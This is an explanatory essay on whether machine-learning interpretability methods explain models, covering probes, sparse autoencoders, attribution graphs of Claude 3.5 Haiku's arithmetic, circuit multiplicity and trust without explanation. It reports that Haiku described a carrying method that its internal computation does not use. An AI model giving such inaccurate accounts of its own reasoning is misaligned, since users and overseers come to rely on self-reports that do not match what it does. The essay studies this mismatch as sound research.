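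Two networks with one input show how this can happen:

First network: relu(x)

Second network: 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

Suppose two networks each take a single input x, and both return 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. If 0 is the baseline, any complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, has to give x a score of 1 in both networks. But if x drops from 1 to 0.9, the first network's output falls to 0.9 and the second's rises to 1.1. Suppose x is an applicant's debt and the output is her risk score. She learns from the heatmap that her debt contributed 1 to the score, but she can't tell from it whether paying off a little of the debt would help or hurt her.

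The theorems are about what can happen in a flexible class of models, so they don't imply that heatmaps of real networks are usually misleading. They also don't cover some methods, such as the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient would give the applicant the right answer about a small repayment, but possibly the wrong one about a large repayment. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended starting from a specific question and answering it by running the model on changed inputs. To tell the applicant what would happen if she paid off a tenth of her debt, the bank can run the model with the lower figure.

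### Reading a property out of the activations

Probes use a network's internal activations, which LIME and Shapley values do not require, so they may seem to come closer to its mechanism. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences in which people have labelled each word's part of speech. She records the activations at one layer and trains a small model, the probe, to predict the labels from them, keeping the language model's weights fixed. She then tests the probe on new sentences. Zednik discusses this method as diagnostic classification.

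If the probe does well, the researcher can predict parts of speech from the activations and has found a mathematical relation between the two, but she does not yet know whether the network uses that relation. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to network A that computes relu(x1 − x2), and give it an outgoing weight of 0. When exactly one input is on, a probe can now identify it perfectly, since the new unit outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). But the unit has no effect on the network's output, and A still works by counting. The little-used sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' addition network was a milder case of this.

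A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. A flexible probe with enough examples might memorise which words are nouns, even if the activations only identify each word. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, any success comes from memorising. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Some popular probes learned the random labels almost as well as real parts of speech, so their selectivity was low. Simple linear probes were about as accurate on the real task and much more selective.

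A selective probe is better evidence that the activations make a property easy to read out, but the third unit in A would pass this test too. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by erasing properties from the language model BERT:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
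3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Let the rest of the network continue from the altered activations, and measure how much worse it predicts missing words.
5. Compare this with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

They found that a probe's accuracy in reading out a property was a poor guide to how much losing that property harmed BERT's performance.

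Erasure may leave a non-linear trace of the property, which later layers may be able to use. It may also remove other information correlated with the property, and losing that information could be what harms the network's performance. Even without these problems, erasure would show only that the network uses the property somewhere, whereas a mechanistic explanation must also identify which operations use it and how.

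Researchers can also remove information before training. Boge and Mosig describe work in particle physics on networks that learned to separate signals from background data. Adding physically meaningful quantities to the training data hardly improved one network. In another study, statistically removing information about such quantities ruined performance. Together, these results suggest that the networks were already extracting the quantities from raw data. Boge and Mosig stress that this shows what a network has learned but not how it acquires or stores it. That may be enough for a physicist who wants to know which properties distinguish the signals.

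### Predicting features that mean nothing

Most critics of probes accept that if a probe accurately predicts a property, the model it was applied to contains information about that property. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, question even this for one widely used method. Researchers take a word's embedding, the list of numbers that a language model starts from, and train another model to predict from it the features that people associate with the word, such as being a bird for "raven". If the predictions are good, they often conclude that the embedding contains this knowledge.

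Herasimchyk and colleagues used BERT's embeddings, which have 768 numbers each, and three collections of features. The McRae collection covers 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features, with an average of 13.4 features per noun. The Buchanan collection covers 4,436 concepts, including adjectives and verbs. In both, a concept either has a feature or lacks it, and it lacks nearly all of them. The Binder collection instead has ratings from 0 to 6 for 534 concepts on 62 dimensions, such as how bright something is.

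They compared two prediction methods, partial least squares regression (which is linear) and a network with one hidden layer. Both compress the embedding to a small set of numbers before predicting the features. Earlier studies had often used too large a set, between 50 and 300, so their models overfitted the training words. With 300 numbers instead of 25, the linear method's score for McRae rose from 0.33 to 0.79 on the training words but did not improve on new ones. At the best settings, the two methods performed almost equally well.

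For McRae and Buchanan, the score compares a model's ten highest-ranked features with the correct ones, and 1 is perfect. For Binder, it is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. Herasimchyk and colleagues also replaced the real features with three kinds of meaningless target. One consisted entirely of random numbers. Another gave each concept randomly chosen features, but as many as it really has. The third used the difference in length between the concept's name and the feature's name, so "sun" and "bright" would get 3. To find the highest score the method could reach, they also had it predict each set of targets from those same targets. These are the results for the linear method:

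| What the model predicts | From | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features | Themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled features | BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled features | Themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random numbers | Themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Differences in name length | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
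| Differences in name length | Themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The score of 0.25 for McRae is close to the 0.27 that the method reached when its input was the correct answers. Even that score was low, partly because 67% of the McRae features each belong to only one concept. If that concept is among the test words, the training data contain no example of the feature. A low score may therefore reflect the collection and the method more than the embeddings, and a researcher can't conclude from scores of 0.25 for McRae and 0.18 for Buchanan that BERT captures the McRae features better.

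The Binder result is the most striking because the model predicted differences in name length, which have nothing to do with meaning, about as well as it predicted the real ratings. (The paper's text gives the correlation as 0.73 instead of 0.71, and reports no significant difference from 0.74.) Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that many features tie in this ranking, which would make the correlation a bad measure. Another possible reason is that a long feature name differs greatly in length from most short words, so a model could rank the features fairly well without using the embedding. Comparing the results with those of a model that always predicts the average ranking would help to settle this.

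In another experiment they corrupted the McRae features that identify a concept's category, so that a raven might be labelled a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They found this surprising, given how important such categories are to meaning. The small drop is less surprising if these features are a small part of the total. A raven has three of them, and the average concept has more than 13 features of all kinds.

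The real features still scored much higher than the shuffled ones, so the embeddings must contain something related to them. Herasimchyk and colleagues think it is similarity between concepts. If the embedding of "raven" is close to that of "crow", a model that has learned that crows have wings can predict that ravens do too, even if nothing in either embedding represents wings. To test this, they measured the proportion of each concept's ten nearest neighbours in the feature collection that were also its neighbours in the predictions. For Binder, the proportion was 0.56 with the real ratings, 0.30 with differences in name length and 0.19 with random numbers. This measure therefore distinguished the real ratings from the two meaningless sets of features, which the correlation had not done.

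It did not do so for the one-hidden-layer network, which scored 0.36 on this measure with the real McRae features and 0.33 with differences in name length, according to the paper's appendix. A researcher who measures similarity therefore still needs meaningless targets for comparison.

Herasimchyk and colleagues used embeddings taken from before BERT's first layer and did not alter anything inside BERT. Their experiments test what someone can infer about an embedding's contents from a good prediction. To find out whether BERT uses those contents when it predicts a word, they would have had to change the contents and observe BERT's output.

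## Whether features and circuits amount to mechanistic explanations

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance which property to look for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find a network's parts without specifying them in advance, and then work out how those parts produce the network's outputs. The field's name implies that the results are mechanistic explanations.

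Single units in a language model are seldom good candidates for the parts of a mechanism, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. This may happen because the model represents more properties than it has units and spreads each property over many of them, an arrangement called superposition. If superposition is common, the parts to look for are features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that each represent one property. The network that adds modulo 113 had parts of this kind, since it spread a single cosine over 44 units.

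### Taking activations apart

To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that copies a list of the model's activations by way of a longer list in which most entries are 0. If h is the list of activations at one place in the model, the autoencoder computes:

f = relu(W·h + b)

ĥ = V·f + c

Here f holds the feature activations and ĥ is the attempted copy of h. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise:

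|h − ĥ|² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of V is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually fix these columns at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging V.

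Suppose a model uses two units for three properties, in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If W and V both contain these directions and the biases are 0, the autoencoder gives:

| Properties present | Activations of the two units | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| Third, at strength 3 | (−1.5, −2.6) | 0, 0, 3 |
| Both of these | (0.5, −2.6) | 0.5, 0, 2 |

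When only one property is present, the autoencoder recovers it exactly, even though the first unit responds to all three. When two are present, they interfere, and it underestimates both. The method therefore relies on the assumptions that few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted these assumptions, even if the method seems to find features from the data alone.

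Training the autoencoder is the first step at which researchers measure success by prediction. A good autoencoder can predict all the activations from a few numbers, but the model may not use everything that the autoencoder reproduces. To reproduce the activations well, an autoencoder would need a feature even for a hidden unit that has no effect on the output because its outgoing weight is 0.

### Labels that predict activations

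Researchers then need to know what each feature represents. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of single units, and researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, soon applied the method to features. It works roughly as follows:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is strongly active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a label, such as "numbers that end in 6".
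3. Give a language model the label and some other passages, and have it predict how active the feature is at each word.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Researchers score a feature's label by how well it predicts the feature's activations. A person with a high-scoring label can predict when the feature is active but doesn't know from the label what later layers do with it.

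In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a mistake that such a score might miss. They looked at passages in which one feature was active and thought it represented sums ending in 5. It actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, 1,000 end in 5, and only 200 of those combine a 6 with a 9. The wrong label therefore makes 800 false predictions across all 10,000 sums, but a scorer using ordinary text, where sums are rare, might see few of them. The mistake matters for the mechanism because this feature comes one step before the features for the sum's last digit.

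### From features to circuits

A list of features gives at best a model's parts, without showing how they interact. To find out how they interact, Ameisen and colleagues built a second model out of features. A transformer alternates attention steps, which move information between positions in the text, with blocks of hidden units, which process it at each position. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the hidden units with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one.

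They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. The original model with these features in place of its hidden units is the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.)

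That is too inaccurate for studying a particular output, so the researchers build a more closely fitted version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention steps look.
2. Make the replacement model's attention steps look in the same places.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.
4. For each pair of connected features, multiply the earlier one's activation by the weight of its connection to the later one.

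The products from the last step are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. The researchers then discard nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, they label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

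The fitted version reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only because the error terms make up any difference, so its accuracy is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues accept this and treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. These tests also involve prediction, because they require predicting the effects of an intervention, and a replacement that produces the right outputs through the wrong mechanism will often get those effects wrong.

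### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues' clearest example is a sum that Haiku completes correctly, 36 + 59 = 95. The graph contains several parallel pathways, and the main division is between those that estimate the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit:

| Pathway | Features for the inputs | Features that combine them | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Near 36, near 60 | "Near 36 plus near 60" | Near 92 |
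| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The features in the middle column work like entries in a memorised addition table.

This middle step has a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature is active whenever u(a) + v(b) is positive, where u depends on the first number and v on the second. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) are both positive. Adding them gives the same total as adding u(1) + v(3) and u(2) + v(4), so at least one of the latter two must also be positive. A feature meant to detect sums of 5 would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. To detect the sum reliably, a feature must read from earlier features that have already combined particular pairs.

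The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their normal values:

| Features suppressed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Haiku's 98 looks like the result of adding 9 to 9, but the same reasoning would give 92 in the next row, where Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to make too much of the exact numbers.

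In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it got its answer. Its response described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers computed a graph for this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process.

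The school method that Haiku described predicts the right answer to every sum, so correct answers can't show whether Haiku uses it. The answer of 98 can't show this either, because carrying also gives 98 if the 6 becomes a 9. The third row of the table is better evidence. Someone who carries and loses the sum of the last digits knows only that the answer is in the eighties or nineties, but Haiku's answers stayed within a range of about 5. Replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 0 + 1 would be a more decisive test. The school method would then give 81, because there is no 1 to carry. Separate pathways should give 91, the number near 92 that ends in 1.

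Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku has to add 9 and 6 to predict the last digit of the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

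These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### The case for calling these explanations mechanistic

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attempt such a clarification by defining mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

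A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not a larger system that includes written reasoning or tools, so Haiku's statement about carrying doesn't qualify. An ontic explanation, in the sense used here, cites things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. An explanation is falsifiable if some result could show that it is wrong. For example, the answer of 91 rules out the explanation that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself.

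The definition rests on the claim that a network which handles new cases well already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the form of computations over representations, so researchers can extract the explanation and do not have to invent it. To decide whether activations represent a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the network misrepresents the property. A probe tests only the first condition. The feature for 6 + 9 plausibly meets all three, because it is active when such digits are involved, suppressing it changes the answer, and replacing it makes Haiku name the wrong year.

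Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its steps match the network's own. They measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely the activations implied by the explanation match the real ones at each layer. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but it can still miss a mistake about causes, such as the false claim that network A's correcting unit takes its input from its counting unit. That claim fails the requirement that explanations be causal-mechanistic, but researchers have to intervene on the network to discover that it is false.

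The causal requirement also counts against some of the field's results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a causal chain without unexplained gaps, but attribution graphs contain error terms and take the attention patterns as given. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Experiments have to show whether researchers have found explanations that meet their definition.

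### Many circuits in one network

A circuit that performs a task may be one of many that do. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in their small network for exclusive or by running each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then interpreted every unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. When they started from their two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's activations.

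Larger networks made the problem worse. As hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 units each, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of these differences are probably minor, since a circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a different circuit. Others depend on how coarsely researchers read the results. Network A, for example, also fits an algorithm made of logic gates, which returns 1 if at least one input is on but not both. Its first unit then stands for "at least one", and its second for "both". An engineer can compare this with the counting algorithm by changing the second unit:

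| Input and change | A's output | Counting algorithm | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), second unit set to 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1), second unit set to 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0), second unit set to 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Both algorithms pass if a researcher treats every output above 0.5 as "on" and the rest as "off", but only the counting algorithm passes if she uses the actual numbers. A stricter test can therefore rule out some rival accounts, though nobody has shown that it would always leave just one.

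Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, so having several would be harmless. Researchers could prefer the simplest circuit, but simplicity did not single one out in these experiments. They could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Large models trained on varied data might have fewer rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects this must show it. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

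Researchers describe addition in language models in different ways. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues attribute it to a collection of rules of thumb that single units carry out. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe it with waves, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think their features broadly agree with both accounts, but they found some that the waves don't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. The two accounts may be partial descriptions of one mechanism. To find out, researchers would need to look for an intervention whose results the accounts predict differently.

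### Maps that fit any algorithm

In the swap test for causal abstraction, a researcher pairs each variable in an algorithm with something in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the pairing can use functions of unlimited complexity, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that performs it.

The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that every input produces a different pattern of activations at each layer, so a complicated enough function can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables. The second is that, for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it. After a swap, the function can then return a pattern that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The network therefore passes the test even though the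 function is computing the algorithm.

The theorem doesn't apply to network A because its hidden activations are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which violates the first assumption. Network A therefore can't match the algorithm that detects the two cases separately. Large networks are less likely to be exempt. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision will almost certainly produce different hidden activations for different inputs.

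They also showed that researchers can find such functions in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order the names appear in. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible function, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly, although those models could not do the task.

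Linear functions, which only take weighted sums of activations, did not produce this result. In the largest model, the match under a linear function improved during training along with the model's performance, and became nearly perfect only at the end. This suggests that researchers can answer the objection by using simple functions and checking that the same method fails on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues respond that limiting the test to linear functions assumes that networks encode information linearly, and they cite evidence that networks encode some information in other ways. Anthropic's features involve only a weighted sum and a threshold, so the theorem does not make attribution graphs trivial. But if Haiku stores some property in a more complicated form, the transcoder may split it into misleading pieces or miss it.

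### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Another objection applies to the feature labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik and Laurence Aitchison trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomized weights. They labelled the features automatically and scored the labels by how useful they were for predicting when the features activate. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models.

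A random network has learned nothing about language, but different words still produce different activations in it, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word, and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activation well. Similarly, some heatmaps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. In both cases, the method may be describing the network's inputs rather than the network. Heap and colleagues did find, however, that the features of trained models tended to be more abstract, a difference that the average scores did not reveal.

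This is strong evidence against using label scores to show that researchers have found a mechanism, but much weaker evidence against the explanation of how a model adds 36 + 59, which also rests on interventions. A random network does not get the sum right, so no feature in it could be responsible for the 5 in 95.

### Whether networks come apart

Stein's 2026 conference abstract, *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, questions whether networks have the right structure for a mechanistic explanation at all, whereas the previous objections are about how to choose between proposed mechanisms. Several authors argue that sufficiently complex systems resist decomposition into parts, and neural networks seem to be this complex. Stein concludes that either networks are less complex than they appear, or mechanistic interpretability does not provide genuine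 mechanistic explanations. He holds that empirical evidence counts against the first option and that case studies of the field's central examples support the second.

Rabiza takes the opposite view in a 2026 version of his paper. He applies decomposition, localisation and recomposition to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on image recognition and language, and finds that the research fits the mechanistic pattern.

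Stein's abstract names neither his evidence nor his case studies, so for now readers can only compare his conclusion with published results, some of which support it. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components, such as layers and units, and that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that are never active together can still have strong connections in the replacement model's weights, which makes it hard to read a general wiring diagram from those weights.

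But a system that does not divide into units may still divide into other parts. The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the elements within each part interact much more strongly than the parts do with each other. Haiku's last-digit and size pathways seem to fit this definition for 36 + 59, because suppressing the last-digit features left the size features mostly intact. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied divides into frequencies. Stein's conclusion is therefore too general if it covers every network and every task, though it may well be right about many of the prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues gained no satisfying insight.

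### Graphs and the 3M requirement

A sparse autoencoder's labelled features could meet at most the first half of the 3M requirement, the half about parts rather than causal relations. The features are candidate parts, and they do not explain any output without an account of what those parts do and how they are organised.

It is also uncertain whether features are real parts, because what researchers find depends partly on their tools. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found features that were active on some of them, but none that was active on all. Larger transcoders tended to produce more specific features. By Craver's tests, a real part should have stable properties that independent methods can detect. The feature for 6 + 9 does fairly well by this standard, since it plays the same role in sums, tables and journal references, but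 researchers have tested many other features less thoroughly.

For the second half of the requirement, an attribution graph correctly describes the causal relations in the replacement model. Those in the original model can differ, so the graph is only a how-possibly model of the original until someone tests it. When the 18-layer model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark", a transcoder that treats each layer separately shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another through several layers. The cross-layer version merges the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, so its graph does not show this exchange. If the original model works by such an exchange, the cross-layer graph has the right components but misrepresents how they are organised.

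The tests give moderate support to the graphs in general. When Ameisen and colleagues removed single features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs implied. When they made the same change in both models, the results were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that their procedure guarantees some of the effects on features in the layers where they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

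The account of 36 + 59 is therefore a mechanism sketch, with good evidence for its main claim that Haiku computes the sum's size and last digit separately. It is more than a how-possibly model, because suppressing features in Haiku itself changed the answers largely as that claim implies. The individual edges in the graph have less support. The account of modular addition is more complete, because the network still worked after Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the hidden units' activations with a formula.

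Other graphs have gaps in the places that matter most, though some of these gaps are marked. When the researchers gave Haiku a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so a reader can see that the graph does not explain why Haiku refused. The gap left by attention is easier to overlook. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not show that Haiku attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt". In July 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic began to fill this gap by extending the graphs to show which pairs of features direct attention from one word to another.

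## When prediction or description is enough

Even the best graphs of a language model leave out most of its mechanism, but many people who deal with trained models would have no use for a complete account. Zednik asks what each of them has to know to do their job. He takes a list of roles from Richard Tomsett and colleagues (2018) and applies it to a bank's loan model:

| Role | At the bank | What this person has to know | Question |
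|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the details | The format of each entry, and which output to pass on | What |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | That a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk | Why |
| Examiner | Regulator | Whether the model links a foreign place of birth with risk | Why |
| Data-subject | Past borrower whose records the bank used for training | Which of his personal data the system holds | Why |
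| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which facts about her counted | Why |
| Creator | Engineer | Which internal variables produce the score, and sometimes on which hardware | How, where |

A "why" question, in Zednik's sense, is about what the inputs and outputs stand for in the world. Normally only the creators have to look inside the system. The others look "out", as he puts it, at the environment where the system learned or where people use it. He also appeals to ownership, since an applicant owns her data but the company owns the processes that handle them.

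The executor may need even less than Zednik suggests. Suppose the bank has files on 500 earlier borrowers with scores near 0.794, and 390 of them failed to repay. The employee can then tell what such a score means from a simple description of how past scores relate to repayment.

A regulator can change the place of birth in a thousand applications and check whether the scores change, but this test may not be enough. If the model can infer from other entries that someone was born abroad, it may rely on that fact even though changing the place of birth makes no difference. To find out, the regulator could compare how the model treats different groups or, with access to the model's internals, look for a representation of foreign birth in its activations and erase it.

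### Trusting a good record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can rely on an opaque model if it has a good enough record. According to Boge's summary of their view in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, extensive testing, cross-validation and robustness analysis may be enough to make a model's outputs credible. In cross-validation, researchers fit a model several times and hold back a different part of the data for testing each time. In robustness analysis, they check whether the results still hold when the model or its assumptions change.

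The argument belongs to a tradition in the theory of knowledge called reliabilism:

1. A person has good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.
2. People can find out by testing that a process does this, even if they don't know how it works.
3. Therefore, people can have good grounds for believing a model's outputs without knowing how it produces them.

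Durán and Karin Jongsma made a similar case for medical algorithms in 2021. The argument only justifies believing outputs, just as a sailor is right to trust a barometer that has been accurate for years. A reliabilist can therefore agree that a good record does not explain anything.

The second premise holds if later cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower for similar cases. But the network in the tank story could have classified 3,000 photographs correctly and then failed on the first friendly tank under a cloudy sky.

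Boge mentions several authors who think that a track record is sometimes not enough. Eamon Duede argues that scientists may want to know whether a model obeys certain principles before they estimate its reliability. Luigi Scorzato argues that the less interpretable a model is, the harder it is to assess its uncertainty, and therefore its reliability. A reliabilist can accept both points, because in both cases knowledge of how a model works is further evidence of its reliability.

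People do not always choose the option with the better record. Boge cites a question that asked people at a conference to imagine they needed cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, or a robot, with a 2% risk, but no one knew how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. If both figures were correct for these patients, 13 more in every 100 would die with the human surgeon than with the robot. Some attendees may have doubted that the robot's figure would hold for them, which would be reasonable if its earlier patients had differed from them.

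For Boge, explaining the robot would only be a proximate aim. The ultimate aim would be for patients to agree to the most reliable treatment, or for more of them to survive, and a well-run trial might achieve this as well as an explanation would. In science, by contrast, he thinks researchers ultimately want to understand phenomena. Reliable predictions can help them do this but can't replace understanding.

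Sometimes people need to know which facts influenced a system's output, even if the system has a good record. Boge borrows an example from Kevin Baum and colleagues, in which a company's hiring system ranks an applicant called April last, and a decisive factor is that she is a Black woman. If an employee sees an explanation that reveals this and rejects her anyway, he is responsible for the decision. Without such an explanation, it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible. The employee needs to know which facts about April mattered, but not how the system combined them.

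### Justifying a decision

An applicant may also accept that a system is usually right and still want to know whether its decision was fair. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that she should get a justification, which they distinguish from an explanation. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection, since the blood service will test for it. This motive explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

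Babic and colleagues think LIME and SHAP are meant to give motivating reasons but don't, because both methods approximate the model after it has made a decision. They want the people who use a model to give normative reasons instead. If the model ranks patients waiting for a kidney, these reasons might include each patient's need and chance of a successful transplant, along with a rule that race must never count. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if no one can explain it.

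They support this with two comparisons. Doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but they trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee those trials. An appeal court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave for a decision and does not investigate what led her to it.

Like the reliabilist argument, the comparison with paracetamol holds only if future patients resemble past ones. Babic and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the comparison with judges in a footnote. An appeal court would care if the judge had taken a bribe, so her actual motive can matter even when her written reasons are sound. A loan model that relied on place of birth might be a similar case, even if the bank's stated reasons were good.

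Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so they conclude that understanding is not enough for trust. They are right, but the example also suggests a reason to want understanding. Few patients drive red sports cars, so someone who checked only how the organs were distributed would probably never discover the rule.

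A justification can also depend on facts about how a model performs. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as White patients. Babic and colleagues say that the policy may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker. It may be unsound if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more cases among Black patients. To find out, the hospital has to compare the measure's errors in the two groups, which requires describing those errors but perhaps not the mechanism behind them.

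Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also thinks people can often judge a decision without knowing the mechanism. In his view, an explanation is often enough if it tracks the system's behaviour and has roughly the form of everyday explanations, which cite beliefs and desires. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. A player who knows nothing about the program can treat the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst, and expect it to play one of the top four.

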